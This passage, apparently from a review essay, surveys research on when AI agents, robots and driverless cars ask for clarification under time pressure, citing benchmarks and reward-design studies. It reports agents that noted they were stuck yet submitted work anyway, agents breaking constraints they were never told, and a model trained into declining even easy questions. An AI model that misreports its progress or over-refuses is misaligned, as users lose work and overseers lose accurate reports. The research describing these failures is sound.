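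Companies could most usefully report how long the slowest 1% of requests waited, both in a normal hour and in the busiest hour of the year. An average over the whole year would hide a bad evening like 20 December. Companies can measure these delays before a disaster by simulating a power cut and sending their assistants the resulting surge of requests.

Companies should measure error rates in the same exercise, since people may make more mistakes when they answer in a hurry. Assistants could review recorded scenes with known answers, mixed in with real requests. Companies should count a wrong "go" separately from a wrong "stay", because the harms are so different. To be 95% confident that the error rate for school buses is below one in 900, a company would need about 2,700 test answers with no mistakes.

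Engineers should also test the cars, for example by sending wrong advice to a simulated car and counting how often the car follows it. For software agents, a developer could plant harmless but clearly wrong requests among real ones for several months and record whether users approve more of them over time. Studies of drivers should measure the time until a driver can steer safely through the scene, and include drivers who never reply.

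Finally, evaluators need to compare each reply with what the agent would have done without it, as in the 40 replayed situations with the exploring robot. If Waymo replayed its confirmation requests from the power cut, it could count how many replies changed what the car did and how many of those changes were improvements, and measure how long the cars blocked the street while waiting.

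## Whether agents know when they are unsure

A fixed default works even if the agent doesn't notice that a signal is ambiguous. Waiting, asking and making a test move are much less effective if the agent is confident in the wrong reading, because it then has no reason to do any of them. Near a deadline, the agent also has to judge how long an answer would stay useful.

Suppose one signal in ten is ambiguous. An agent stops when it notices the ambiguity and otherwise guesses, getting it wrong half the time. If a wrong guess is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, this agent does better than one that stops at every signal as long as it overlooks fewer than 18% of the ambiguous ones. If a wrong guess is 1,000 times as bad, it has to overlook fewer than 2%.

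Most of the evidence on how often agents overlook ambiguity comes from software and office tasks.

### HiL-Bench

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks of a kind that strong models could already do, and put three to five gaps in each. Of these gaps, 42% were missing facts, such as how short a "quick pit stop" is. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and the rest were contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

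The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied the missing fact if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The agent had to fill every gap to pass. In the pass rates below, a task counts as passed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
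|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The pass rates understate how well the agents noticed gaps. An agent that resolves each gap 61% of the time will resolve all four in a typical database task only 14% of the time. Given three attempts, it will resolve all four at least once 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

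Elfeki and colleagues suggest that programming was harder because models know enough about ordinary engineering practice to always find a plausible guess, whereas a gap in an unfamiliar company's database is easier to recognise.

Many gaps also appeared only after the work began. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not the database itself, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent therefore can't avoid the problem by asking all its questions at the start.

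Agents did not always act when they noticed a gap. On database tasks without the question tool, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems. Adding the tool lowered that share by only 5 percentage points.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.6 passed only about 24% of the two kinds of task combined, so the ranking's scores are safest to compare only with each other. Within the ranking, the best score still roughly doubled in less than a year.

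Some of that gain may not carry over to everyday use. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. The instructions also tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. Because every task has at least three gaps, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would bother people about instructions that were already clear.

### The same tuning in two coding tools

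Whether an agent asks questions also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial and open-source harnesses. With default settings, agents rarely asked questions, partly because some harnesses discouraged or blocked them once the agent had started writing code.

The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions and stronger instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same changes raised the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, from 3% to no more than 15%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, but the rule made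 little difference to Codex.

Codex evidently could ask useful questions but rarely did so by default. A low score can therefore reflect the agent's instructions as much as the model's ability to notice a gap. This also means designers can't assume that a setting that worked in one product will work in another.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, compared kinds of gap in 20,160 runs. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. Context here includes which files or data sources to use, and a constraint is a rule about what the agent may do. They ran every version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses.

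| Version | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% |
| Constraint missing | 78% | 5% | 0% |

An agent without a goal usually gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent that doesn't know about a rule can finish the job without any sign of trouble. By a rough calculation from the published averages, agents asked in about 30% of runs with a missing goal but only 4% of runs with a missing constraint. Although it is a little unfair to mark agents down for breaking rules they never saw, the result suggests that designers should not rely on an agent's uncertainty to keep it within limits it hasn't been told about.

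Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, so the researchers used results from the complete version to estimate the effect of answers. They estimated that asking would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing and by 3 when a constraint was missing.

The harness again mattered more than the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 27% of the incomplete runs, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses.

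The stakes seem to influence agents less than they should. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent setups on vague instructions for managing software systems. When the target was unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one, and cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect. People in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment also responded weakly to the stakes.

### Asking a busy user

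Agents adjust to how much an interruption bothers the user, at least when they are told. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from office, programming and tool-using tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on each one to check whether the gap mattered. In some versions every attempt failed, in others the results varied, and in the rest the agent could work out what was missing.

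They then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 of the tool-using tasks, three times each, with different descriptions of the user:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Progress gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on something else but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

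When it had to ask fewer questions, the model seems to have kept the most useful ones. It asked 62 more questions when given no description of the user than when the user was described as busy, and progress rose by 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. The model also asked most about gaps that made every attempt fail and least about those it could fill itself.

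This is encouraging, but the descriptions also told the model how readily to ask, so it may have been following instructions more than weighing costs. The replies came from a simulated user, and the study did not quantify the delay.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could mislead agents more than leaving the detail out, because the agents confidently assumed a meaning instead of asking. In AM-Bench, a missing goal did more harm than an ambiguous one, but the reverse was true when agents' questions were answered. The estimated success rate was then 37% for missing goals and 32% for ambiguous ones, because agents asked more often when the goal was missing. Ambiguity that allows a plausible guess is therefore especially easy to overlook, and a half-clear wave or "wait, no" is ambiguous in this way.

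### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that notices a gap must still decide how soon to ask. In the short tool-using tasks described earlier, Gulati and colleagues found that an answer about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the work, while an answer about which data to use kept some value until about halfway. They got a different result on code repair:

| Missing fact | Full instructions from the start | Answer 10% of the way in | Answer 50% of the way in | Answer 90% of the way in | No answer |
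|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Context | 67% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 75% |

Here context means background knowledge, such as which team "the team" refers to, and input means the data or files to use.

For goals, inputs and constraints, even a very late answer was better than none. This contradicts the researchers' claim, in their summary, that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Late answers may still have helped because code is easy to rewrite. But some of these repairs took only one action, so an "early" and a "late" answer arrived at the same moment, which makes the decline in the value of later answers look gentler than it was.

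Each kind of fact has different implications for an agent with a deadline.

- **Goal.** The agent should ask before it starts, or do only work that every likely goal requires. A wrong goal can spoil everything that follows.
- **Input.** The agent can spend a little time looking for the right data and ask if it doesn't find them, but it should do so in the first half of the task.
- **Constraint.** The agent should ask before the first action that might break a rule. Code repair shows a steady decline, but a late answer can't undo a deleted file. The tool-using tasks reveal nothing about constraints, because agents succeeded only 12% of the time even with full instructions.
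- **Context.** The evidence is too thin for a rule. The code-repair figures come from 12 combinations of task and model, and agents with no answer did better than agents with full instructions, which is probably chance.

Reply time also matters, but Gulati and colleagues left it out by supplying answers instantly. Suppose an agent has an hour for a tool-using task, doesn't know the goal, and has a user who takes 12 minutes to reply. If it asks at once and keeps working, the answer arrives a fifth of the way in, and its chance of success is about 64%. If it first asks after 26 minutes, the answer arrives after 38, and its chance falls to about 41%, compared with 40% if it never asks.

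Agents often wait until well into a task to ask for clarification. In 300 sessions of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%. These models are now about a year old.

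To time a question well, an agent also has to keep track of time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate job terms under a real time limit. Telling them at each turn how much time was left changed the results, which suggests that they had not been tracking it well themselves. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found a similar weakness in decisions about when to use tools. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that timestamps alone do not solve the problem.

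### Fewer questions with more reasoning

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who developed REVOIR, found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer clarifying questions about ambiguous questions when they thought for longer. GPT-5.4-mini, tested at five levels of reasoning effort, asked very few above the "low" setting, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends, although Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions at any level.

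The researchers think that models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask. Training may encourage this. Elfeki and colleagues point out that most benchmarks supply complete instructions and reward an agent for finishing alone, so a lucky guess scores as well as a sensible question.

Longer reasoning could also change how a model reads a request. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how thinking makes reasoning models interpret "some" and "or" literally. A person who says "some" usually implies "not all", so a model that drops such implications may miss what a user meant. The study is about interpretation and not about when models ask for clarification, so its connection to asking is only a possibility.

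Asking fewer clarifying questions may sometimes be sensible. When somebody asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite covered all the readings by listing the actors from several versions. Answers like this scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, partly because the grading did not penalise length. A voice assistant can do this with film trivia, but not when the readings call for incompatible actions, such as cancelling an order and keeping it.

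Agents do not always ask fewer questions when they deliberate more. When Pu and colleagues compared ways of prompting GPT-5.2, the agents that had to write out a plan asked the most questions. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length.

### Confidence-aware prediction

A robot moving among people can't wait for a language model to reflect, but it can check whether they are behaving as it predicted. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues proposed confidence-aware prediction, in which a robot relies less on its model of a person when that person does something unexpected. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and a faster version of it.

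The robot has a list of places the person might be heading for, and scores each possible movement by how well it serves each goal. It then assumes that

probability of a movement ∝ e^(β × score)

The number β represents the robot's confidence in this model. If β is large, the person almost always makes the highest-scoring movement, and if β is zero, every movement is equally likely. Each time the person moves, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal and β.

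Suppose a shopper can step in any of four directions. The step towards the shelf they seem to want scores 1 and the others score 0. One of those others would put them in the robot's path. The robot starts out with a 90% probability that β is 3 and a 10% probability that it is 0. The shopper then steps away from the shelf, but not into the robot's path.

| Unexpected steps so far | Belief that the model is reliable | Chance that the next step is into the robot's path |
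|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6% |
| 1 | 61% | 12% |
| 2 | 21% | 21% |

One of Lu and colleagues' planners heavily penalises any position where the chance of a collision is 10% or more. With that limit, a single odd step would make the robot keep further away.

The robot doesn't need to know why the shopper turned. They may have seen a friend or forgotten the milk, and neither reason has to be on the robot's list of goals. This is an advantage over methods that choose among listed intentions. But the robot has to see some unexpected behaviour first, so the method gives no warning about a person who walks exactly as predicted until the last half second.

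Earlier versions were slow to calculate, so robots had to move slowly and could account for at most two people. Lu and colleagues simulate many possible paths at once on a graphics processor, so they can update predictions 125 times a second. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.6 centimetres between updates. Lu and colleagues demonstrated the system on a robot moving among several people.

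Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use a group of neural networks to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and have the planner account for that uncertainty. The robot in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) continually estimates whether a person is attentive to danger.

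Wider safety margins can bring back the freezing robot problem, especially in a crowd. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses this by accounting for people's reactions to the robot. The planner makes a plan, simulates how people would respond, measures how wrong its predictions were and sets its safety margin accordingly. Then it plans again with the new margin. The margin's reliability depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

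These four systems are for robots moving around pedestrians. A car at 40 mph has much less room to widen its margin after a surprise, so their results are weak evidence about driving.

### From slow tasks to split-second ones

Good performance on clear instructions is a poor guide to performance on unclear ones. In AM-Bench, the two GPT models did best with complete instructions but worst on average with incomplete ones. This lesson from software agents should also hold for a robot arm or a car, so a robot that recognises 99% of clear gestures could still be bad at noticing an unclear one.

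Late answers also lose value for the same reason whether the agent is halfway through a report or an arm movement. The percentages from one case do not apply to the other, because they depend on how easily the agent can undo its work.

A robot that has no model of a hazard may stay highly confident as it approaches that hazard. Rules such as a speed limit near people therefore have to apply regardless of how confident the robot is.

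The rates at which software agents ask questions are of little use for split-second decisions, which leave no time to ask. Designers also can't expect a stricter written instruction to improve a controller that must react in a tenth of a second. HiL-Bench and LHAW remove information that stays missing until someone supplies it, whereas each new camera frame shows more of a hand's movement, so a robot could be poor at recognising ambiguity at first and still notice it in time.

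Confidence-aware prediction depends on comparing many predictions with what a person then does, which can limit its use for software agents. An agent may get one vague sentence and then an hour of silence, which gives it almost nothing to check its model against.

### Experiments that would settle the question

Researchers need to test the same agent on both clear and ambiguous signals, in the proportions it would meet in use and with a real deadline. In a test of a voice assistant, callers could say "wait, no" one, three or ten seconds before a payment goes through, sometimes to the assistant and sometimes to a child in the room. In a test of a robot arm, a dummy hand could start midway between two objects and turn towards one of them at different moments.

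Researchers should log the agent's belief throughout, so that they can separate three failures: the agent never noticed the ambiguity, noticed it too late, or noticed it in time and acted anyway. They should vary how long a reply takes and run the same signals with a fixed default. To test the effect of reasoning, they should change only the effort setting and use decisions for which the agent cannot cover every interpretation of the signal at once.

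The worse a wrong guess is, the larger the sample researchers would need. In the example at the start of this section, a fixed default was better unless the agent overlooked fewer than 2% of ambiguous signals. To be 95% confident that an agent meets that threshold, researchers would need about 150 ambiguous signals without a miss, or 1,500 signals in all if one in ten is ambiguous. If a wrong guess were only 100 times as bad as a needless stop, 16 ambiguous signals without a miss would be enough.

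## How to train and test this behaviour

Whether an agent asks or guesses depends partly on what its training rewarded. To make a language model more helpful, developers usually ask raters to rank several possible next replies in a conversation, then train the model to write more like the highest-ranked ones.

Training on human ratings can discourage a model from asking questions, because raters judge one reply at a time. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, a list of colleges in New York State looks complete, while "Which Rochester?" looks as if the model hasn't started. The raters never find out that the user meant Rochester, Minnesota. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this is why language models so often assume one meaning, but they did not test that explanation directly.

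### Judging a reply by the turns that follow

Zhang and colleagues made the ranking depend on how the conversation ends.

1. They take a question to which different people expect different answers.
2. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each expected answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each clarifying question.
4. The model gives each user a final answer.
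5. The opening reply that satisfies the largest share of users ranks highest. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three out of five users mean Rochester, New York, and two mean Rochester, Minnesota. A list for the New York city satisfies 60% of users. Asking "Which Rochester?" can satisfy all five, so it ranks higher. Asking "Would you like a long list?" ranks below the direct answer, because it adds a question but the model still has to guess the city and still satisfies only 60%.

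Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 factual questions with three small models. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the final answers matched the ones people expected:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, ranked on one reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, ranked on later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
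| Chooses whether to ask, ranked on later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking on later turns clearly produced better clarifying questions. But some of the benefit of asking may be artificial, because asking also raised scores on questions with only one meaning. The simulated user knew the right answer, so its replies could contain hints, even though the researchers discarded any that stated the answer outright.

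The models learned much less about when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while asking at random at the same rate scored 23.4. Its choices matched human labels of question ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% by chance.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks such as writing a document. For each possible reply, their method simulates how the conversation might continue and then scores the whole exchange:

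reward = task score − length penalty + interactivity score

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Simulating entire conversations is slow, so the researchers looked only a few turns ahead and found that two turns were a good compromise.

The trained model solved 16.5% of maths problems and 13% of coding problems, compared with 12.5% and 11% for the same model simply told to ask questions. Then 201 people each wrote a document with the trained model, the original model or the original model told to ask questions. People using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the original model and were 17.6% more satisfied. People using the model told to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it kept repeating the same questions.

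This is unusually good evidence because real people saved time. But training also made the model ask more often in general. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If one request in ten is ambiguous, that means about 4 more useful questions and 16 more needless ones per 100 requests. The interactivity score may be partly responsible, since needless questions can also raise it.

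### Rewarding information gain

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded each question for what the answer revealed. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to work alongside an agent that handles shop and airline requests. After each of the agent's actions, the clarifier either asks the user something or stays silent. Its reward is

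log-probability of the user's true goal after the answer − log-probability before the question

averaged over the tokens that describe the goal. If an answer raises the average probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. A question that teaches the model nothing earns 0, the same as silence, and a distracting one can earn less than 0.

Without the subtraction, the clarifier lowered the agent's success rate. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the probability after the answer, the clarifier got credit for goals that were already easy to guess. The agent then completed 12.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without a clarifier and 17.8% with the full reward.

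The simulated user gave details only when the clarifier's question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed the goal in reply to vague questions, the clarifier could have earned a high reward without learning to ask good ones.

Across five different agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the rate to 23.0%. As the limit on questions rose, success climbed from about 15% to over 21% and then levelled off or fell. The test was small, with only 50 airline tasks, so a gain of three points there is one or two tasks.

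Information gain is also an imperfect target because, like the information-seeking version of REVOIR, it rewards learning things that would not change what the agent does. Calculating the reward also requires the user's true goal, which developers know in a simulation but rarely in real use.

### Putting delay into the reward

None of these rewards depends on elapsed time. Many developers instead subtract a fixed penalty for each question. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) sets the penalty at 0.03, so a decision that would otherwise score 0.90 scores 0.81 if the agent asked three questions first, however long the replies took.

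For an agent with a deadline, a better reward is

value of the outcome at the time it happens − fee × number of questions

The value the agent receives for an outcome should fall with time, as in Horvitz and Rutledge's model. If the deadline passes, the agent should receive the value of the outcome that occurs when nobody acts. The penalty for asking then only has to account for the annoyance of being interrupted. Developers should also vary how long replies take during training, so the agent learns to ask only when an answer is likely to arrive in time.

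Some speech systems already include time in the reward. *Low-Latency LLM-Based Streaming Multi-Talker ASR with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a system to transcribe several speakers, and capped the delay penalty to keep accuracy the main goal. Raising the weight on delay from 0.05 to 0.2 made the system start a typical turn 170 milliseconds sooner, while its error rate changed by only 0.19 percentage points. Even at the higher weight, delay could remove at most 16.7% of the reward. That limit suits a transcript, which is still useful a second late, but it is far too lenient for a robot arm that has to stop before it reaches a hand.

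Early and late responses need separate scores, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a single average. *HiPLEX* (2026) scores a voice model separately for when it starts to reply, how long it delays and whether it speaks too soon. It also gives any valid reply a better score than no reply, so the model cannot avoid mistakes by staying silent.

Discounting future rewards, a standard technique in reinforcement learning (which trains an agent by rewarding what it does), can make the agent ask questions too late. For example, developers might discount rewards by 10% per step and set a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question. At the start of a ten-step task, a reward of 1 for success at the end counts as only 0.35, so the penalty equals 29% of it. One step before the end, the reward counts as 0.9 and the penalty equals 11% of it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents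 to consult a stronger model, leaves out discounting for this reason. Gulati and colleagues found that answers about the goal are most useful early on, so discounting would delay these questions until the answers help least.

A high fee also delays questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates the best policy for an agent that can search for a missing fact or ask a person who is sometimes unavailable. In its example, the agent asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. When the fee is low, the agent also keeps searching while it waits for the answer.

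### Penalties that teach an agent to always or never ask

Suppose an agent's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without asking, it succeeds on 90% of clear requests and 50% of ambiguous ones. After an answer, it succeeds on 95% of both. Asking therefore raises the expected reward, before any penalty for asking, by 0.05 on a clear request and 0.45 on an ambiguous one. The agent learns to ask every time if the penalty is below 0.05, and never to ask if it is above 0.45. Only a penalty between the two teaches it to ask just when a request is ambiguous, so the clinical penalty of 0.03 would be too low here.

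Even a sensible penalty can fail if one response is right most of the time. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide when to join a group conversation, where silence was correct on about 86% of turns. When training batches had this natural mix, the model quickly learned to stay silent every time, so the researchers balanced them with equal numbers of speaking and silent turns.

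They trained a model first to copy labelled examples and then with rewards:

| Training | Missed chances to speak | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying examples | 52% | 4% |
| Copying, then rewards | 19% | 23% |

The model trained with rewards appears much better at recognising when to speak, but it also interrupts more. Because silence is correct far more often than speech, in 1,000 ordinary turns it would make about 46 fewer misses and 158 more interruptions. It is the better model only if a miss is at least 3.4 times as bad as an interruption. Training on equal numbers of turns that call for speech and silence may have contributed to the extra interruptions, because it taught the model that speaking is right half the time. Nama and colleagues used conversations written by language models, so the rates may differ among real people.

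Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a more surprising failure in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained a small language model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4.5 points, an ideal agent should answer whenever it is more than 82% sure. Answering every question in the mixture would lose points overall.

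Within ten training steps, the model had almost stopped answering the easy questions too, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer. The losses on hard questions had taught it to decline in general. Once it rarely answered, it rarely earned the points that would have taught it to start again. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but the effect of that penalty faded too. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

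Che and colleagues fixed this by making the model answer every question in training and report how confident it was. They rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence, and applied the threshold only afterwards. In the small model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

Their experiments were about declining to answer, which is only analogous to asking, because an agent that asks gets a reply and can still succeed. But the remedy suits agents with deadlines particularly well. The right threshold changes with the stakes and the time left, so it makes sense to train an agent to have accurate beliefs and to calculate the threshold when it has to act. Otherwise, developers would have to retrain it whenever a mistake became more or less serious.

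### Learning from human drivers

Driverless cars can also learn by copying people. Recordings of human driving contain much that nobody has written down, such as how far to edge into a junction or how long to wait after a pedestrian's nod. Sadigh and colleagues used demonstrations to model how attentive drivers react.

A system trained to copy human drivers also learns their bad habits. On the morning the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin, several other vehicles passed it too. A system trained to do what most drivers did there would learn to drive past flashing red lights. It would also learn to follow too closely or roll through stop signs wherever those habits are common. Because crashes are rare in recordings, a habit that occasionally causes one may look harmless in the data.

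Recordings also leave out what the driver knew. A driver may have moved off because the pedestrian made eye contact, which the camera missed. A car that copies only the movement may move off when the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

Developers can remove illegal or risky driving from the data, add penalties for it, and keep fixed rules for situations such as encountering a school bus. They still need a standard of good driving to decide what to remove, and the average driver's behaviour is a poor standard.

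### Comparing a car with an attentive driver

One possible standard is a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo put its software and such a model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), through the same conflicts. Waymo compared how many collisions each had and how many of those would cause injuries.

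The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. Waymo fitted a straight line to the response times of human drivers who were watching the road. If the line were 0.4 seconds plus half the time the danger takes to become clear, the model would respond after 0.6 seconds when a child runs out and the danger is clear within 0.4 seconds. It would respond after 1.4 seconds when a car drifts out of its lane over 2 seconds. Waymo could make the test stricter by lowering the line, which would be like comparing the software with quicker drivers.

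Now suppose the child appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph that can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who responds after 0.6 seconds hits the child at about 20 mph. Software that responds after 0.3 seconds hits the child at about 13 mph. The software passes this comparison, although a driver who had slowed down outside a school might have avoided the child altogether. A test that starts both at the same speed cannot measure the effect of slowing down beforehand. Waymo's test also covered only conflicts that somebody else starts, so it could not measure how often the car causes one.

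A good reference driver has to steer as well as brake. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), NIEON was one of the first to cover both. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a model that usually brakes without steering when it is slow or has plenty of room, but does both at 56 mph with one second to the car ahead. The researchers checked its braking times against human data.

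These models specify how fast a driver should react to a clear danger, but researchers would need a different reference for ambiguous signals. They could show attentive drivers the same unclear wave, record who goes, who waits and for how long, and compare those choices with the best available option.

### Tests in which the world keeps moving

Most tests of language models pause while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running while it thinks. The agent crosses a busy road in one, steers a snake towards food that soon disappears in another, and cooks with a partner in the third. The game advances each time the model has produced a set number of tokens. If the model has not chosen an action by then, the road-crosser and the snake keep going the same way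 by default, and the cook stands still.

An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per step. With 4,000, it scored 0.05 and was often carrying out a plan for a situation that no longer existed. An agent that always answered quickly kept up, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. Wen and colleagues ran a slow planner and a fast responder side by side and let the responder read the planner's unfinished reasoning. The pair scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games.

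Simply cutting off a slow model's reasoning worked badly because the model usually hadn't produced a usable action yet. An agent with a deadline therefore needs an acceptable action ready before it starts to reason, and can replace that action if it finds a better one.

The researchers also checked their results against a real clock. Each token took about 0.047 seconds, so even their shortest step of 4,000 tokens would last about three minutes. The games are a good test of whether an agent notices that the world has changed, but their steps are much longer than the time an agent would have to react to a hand approaching a robot arm.

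Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a much smaller model under far tighter limits. They added three changes one after another to ordinary training, and measured the reward in a snake game:

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
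| The model also sees changes while it thinks | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Time pressure also rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Across their games, models trained in a world that waited for them to act lost at least 97% of their reward at the highest time pressure, while the fully trained model lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. So an agent that performs well without time pressure may be almost useless under it, but training can fix much of the problem. Neither study involved a human signal. Schneider and colleagues' second change is probably the most relevant to human signals, since a robot still thinking about a worker's first movement needs to see the next.

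### Why success rates reward lucky guesses

If a signal has two equally likely meanings, an agent that always guesses will be right half the time. If a benchmark passes a task when any of three attempts succeeds, independent guesses would pass 87.5% of tasks with one such signal. HiL-Bench avoids this by using several missing details that are hard to guess, but the meaning of a wave or a "wait, no" is easier to guess because it has only a few possible readings.

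Some benchmarks lower an agent's score for asking questions. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) tests robots that search for a particular object. It multiplies each success by a factor that shrinks with every question, according to a weight fixed in advance for each type of question. A success after three questions with a weight of 0.1 each counts as 0.74. A failure counts as 0, however good the questions were. This discourages needless questions, but a robot that makes a lucky guess without asking still gets full marks.

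Others measure time. *EVA-Bench* counts late replies, for example, which shows whether a voice agent was slow but not whether it should have waited.

To separate judgement from luck, a test has to score the choice by what the agent could have known when it made it.

### A worked test design

Suppose a robot arm is holding a part above a moving belt. A worker points towards two trays, A and B, and the gesture could equally mean either one. The arm has to place the part before the trays move out of reach.

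The researchers show the same gesture every time and vary three things:

- **The hidden intention.** In one condition the worker wants each tray half the time. In the other, the worker wants tray A 90% of the time.
- **The deadline.** The trays are out of reach after 0.5, 2 or 10 seconds.
- **Whether a mistake can be undone.** Either the worker can move the part to the other tray, or the tray goes straight into an oven and a wrong part ruins the batch.

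To adapt, the agent has to be able to learn which split applies, for example from a list of the day's orders.

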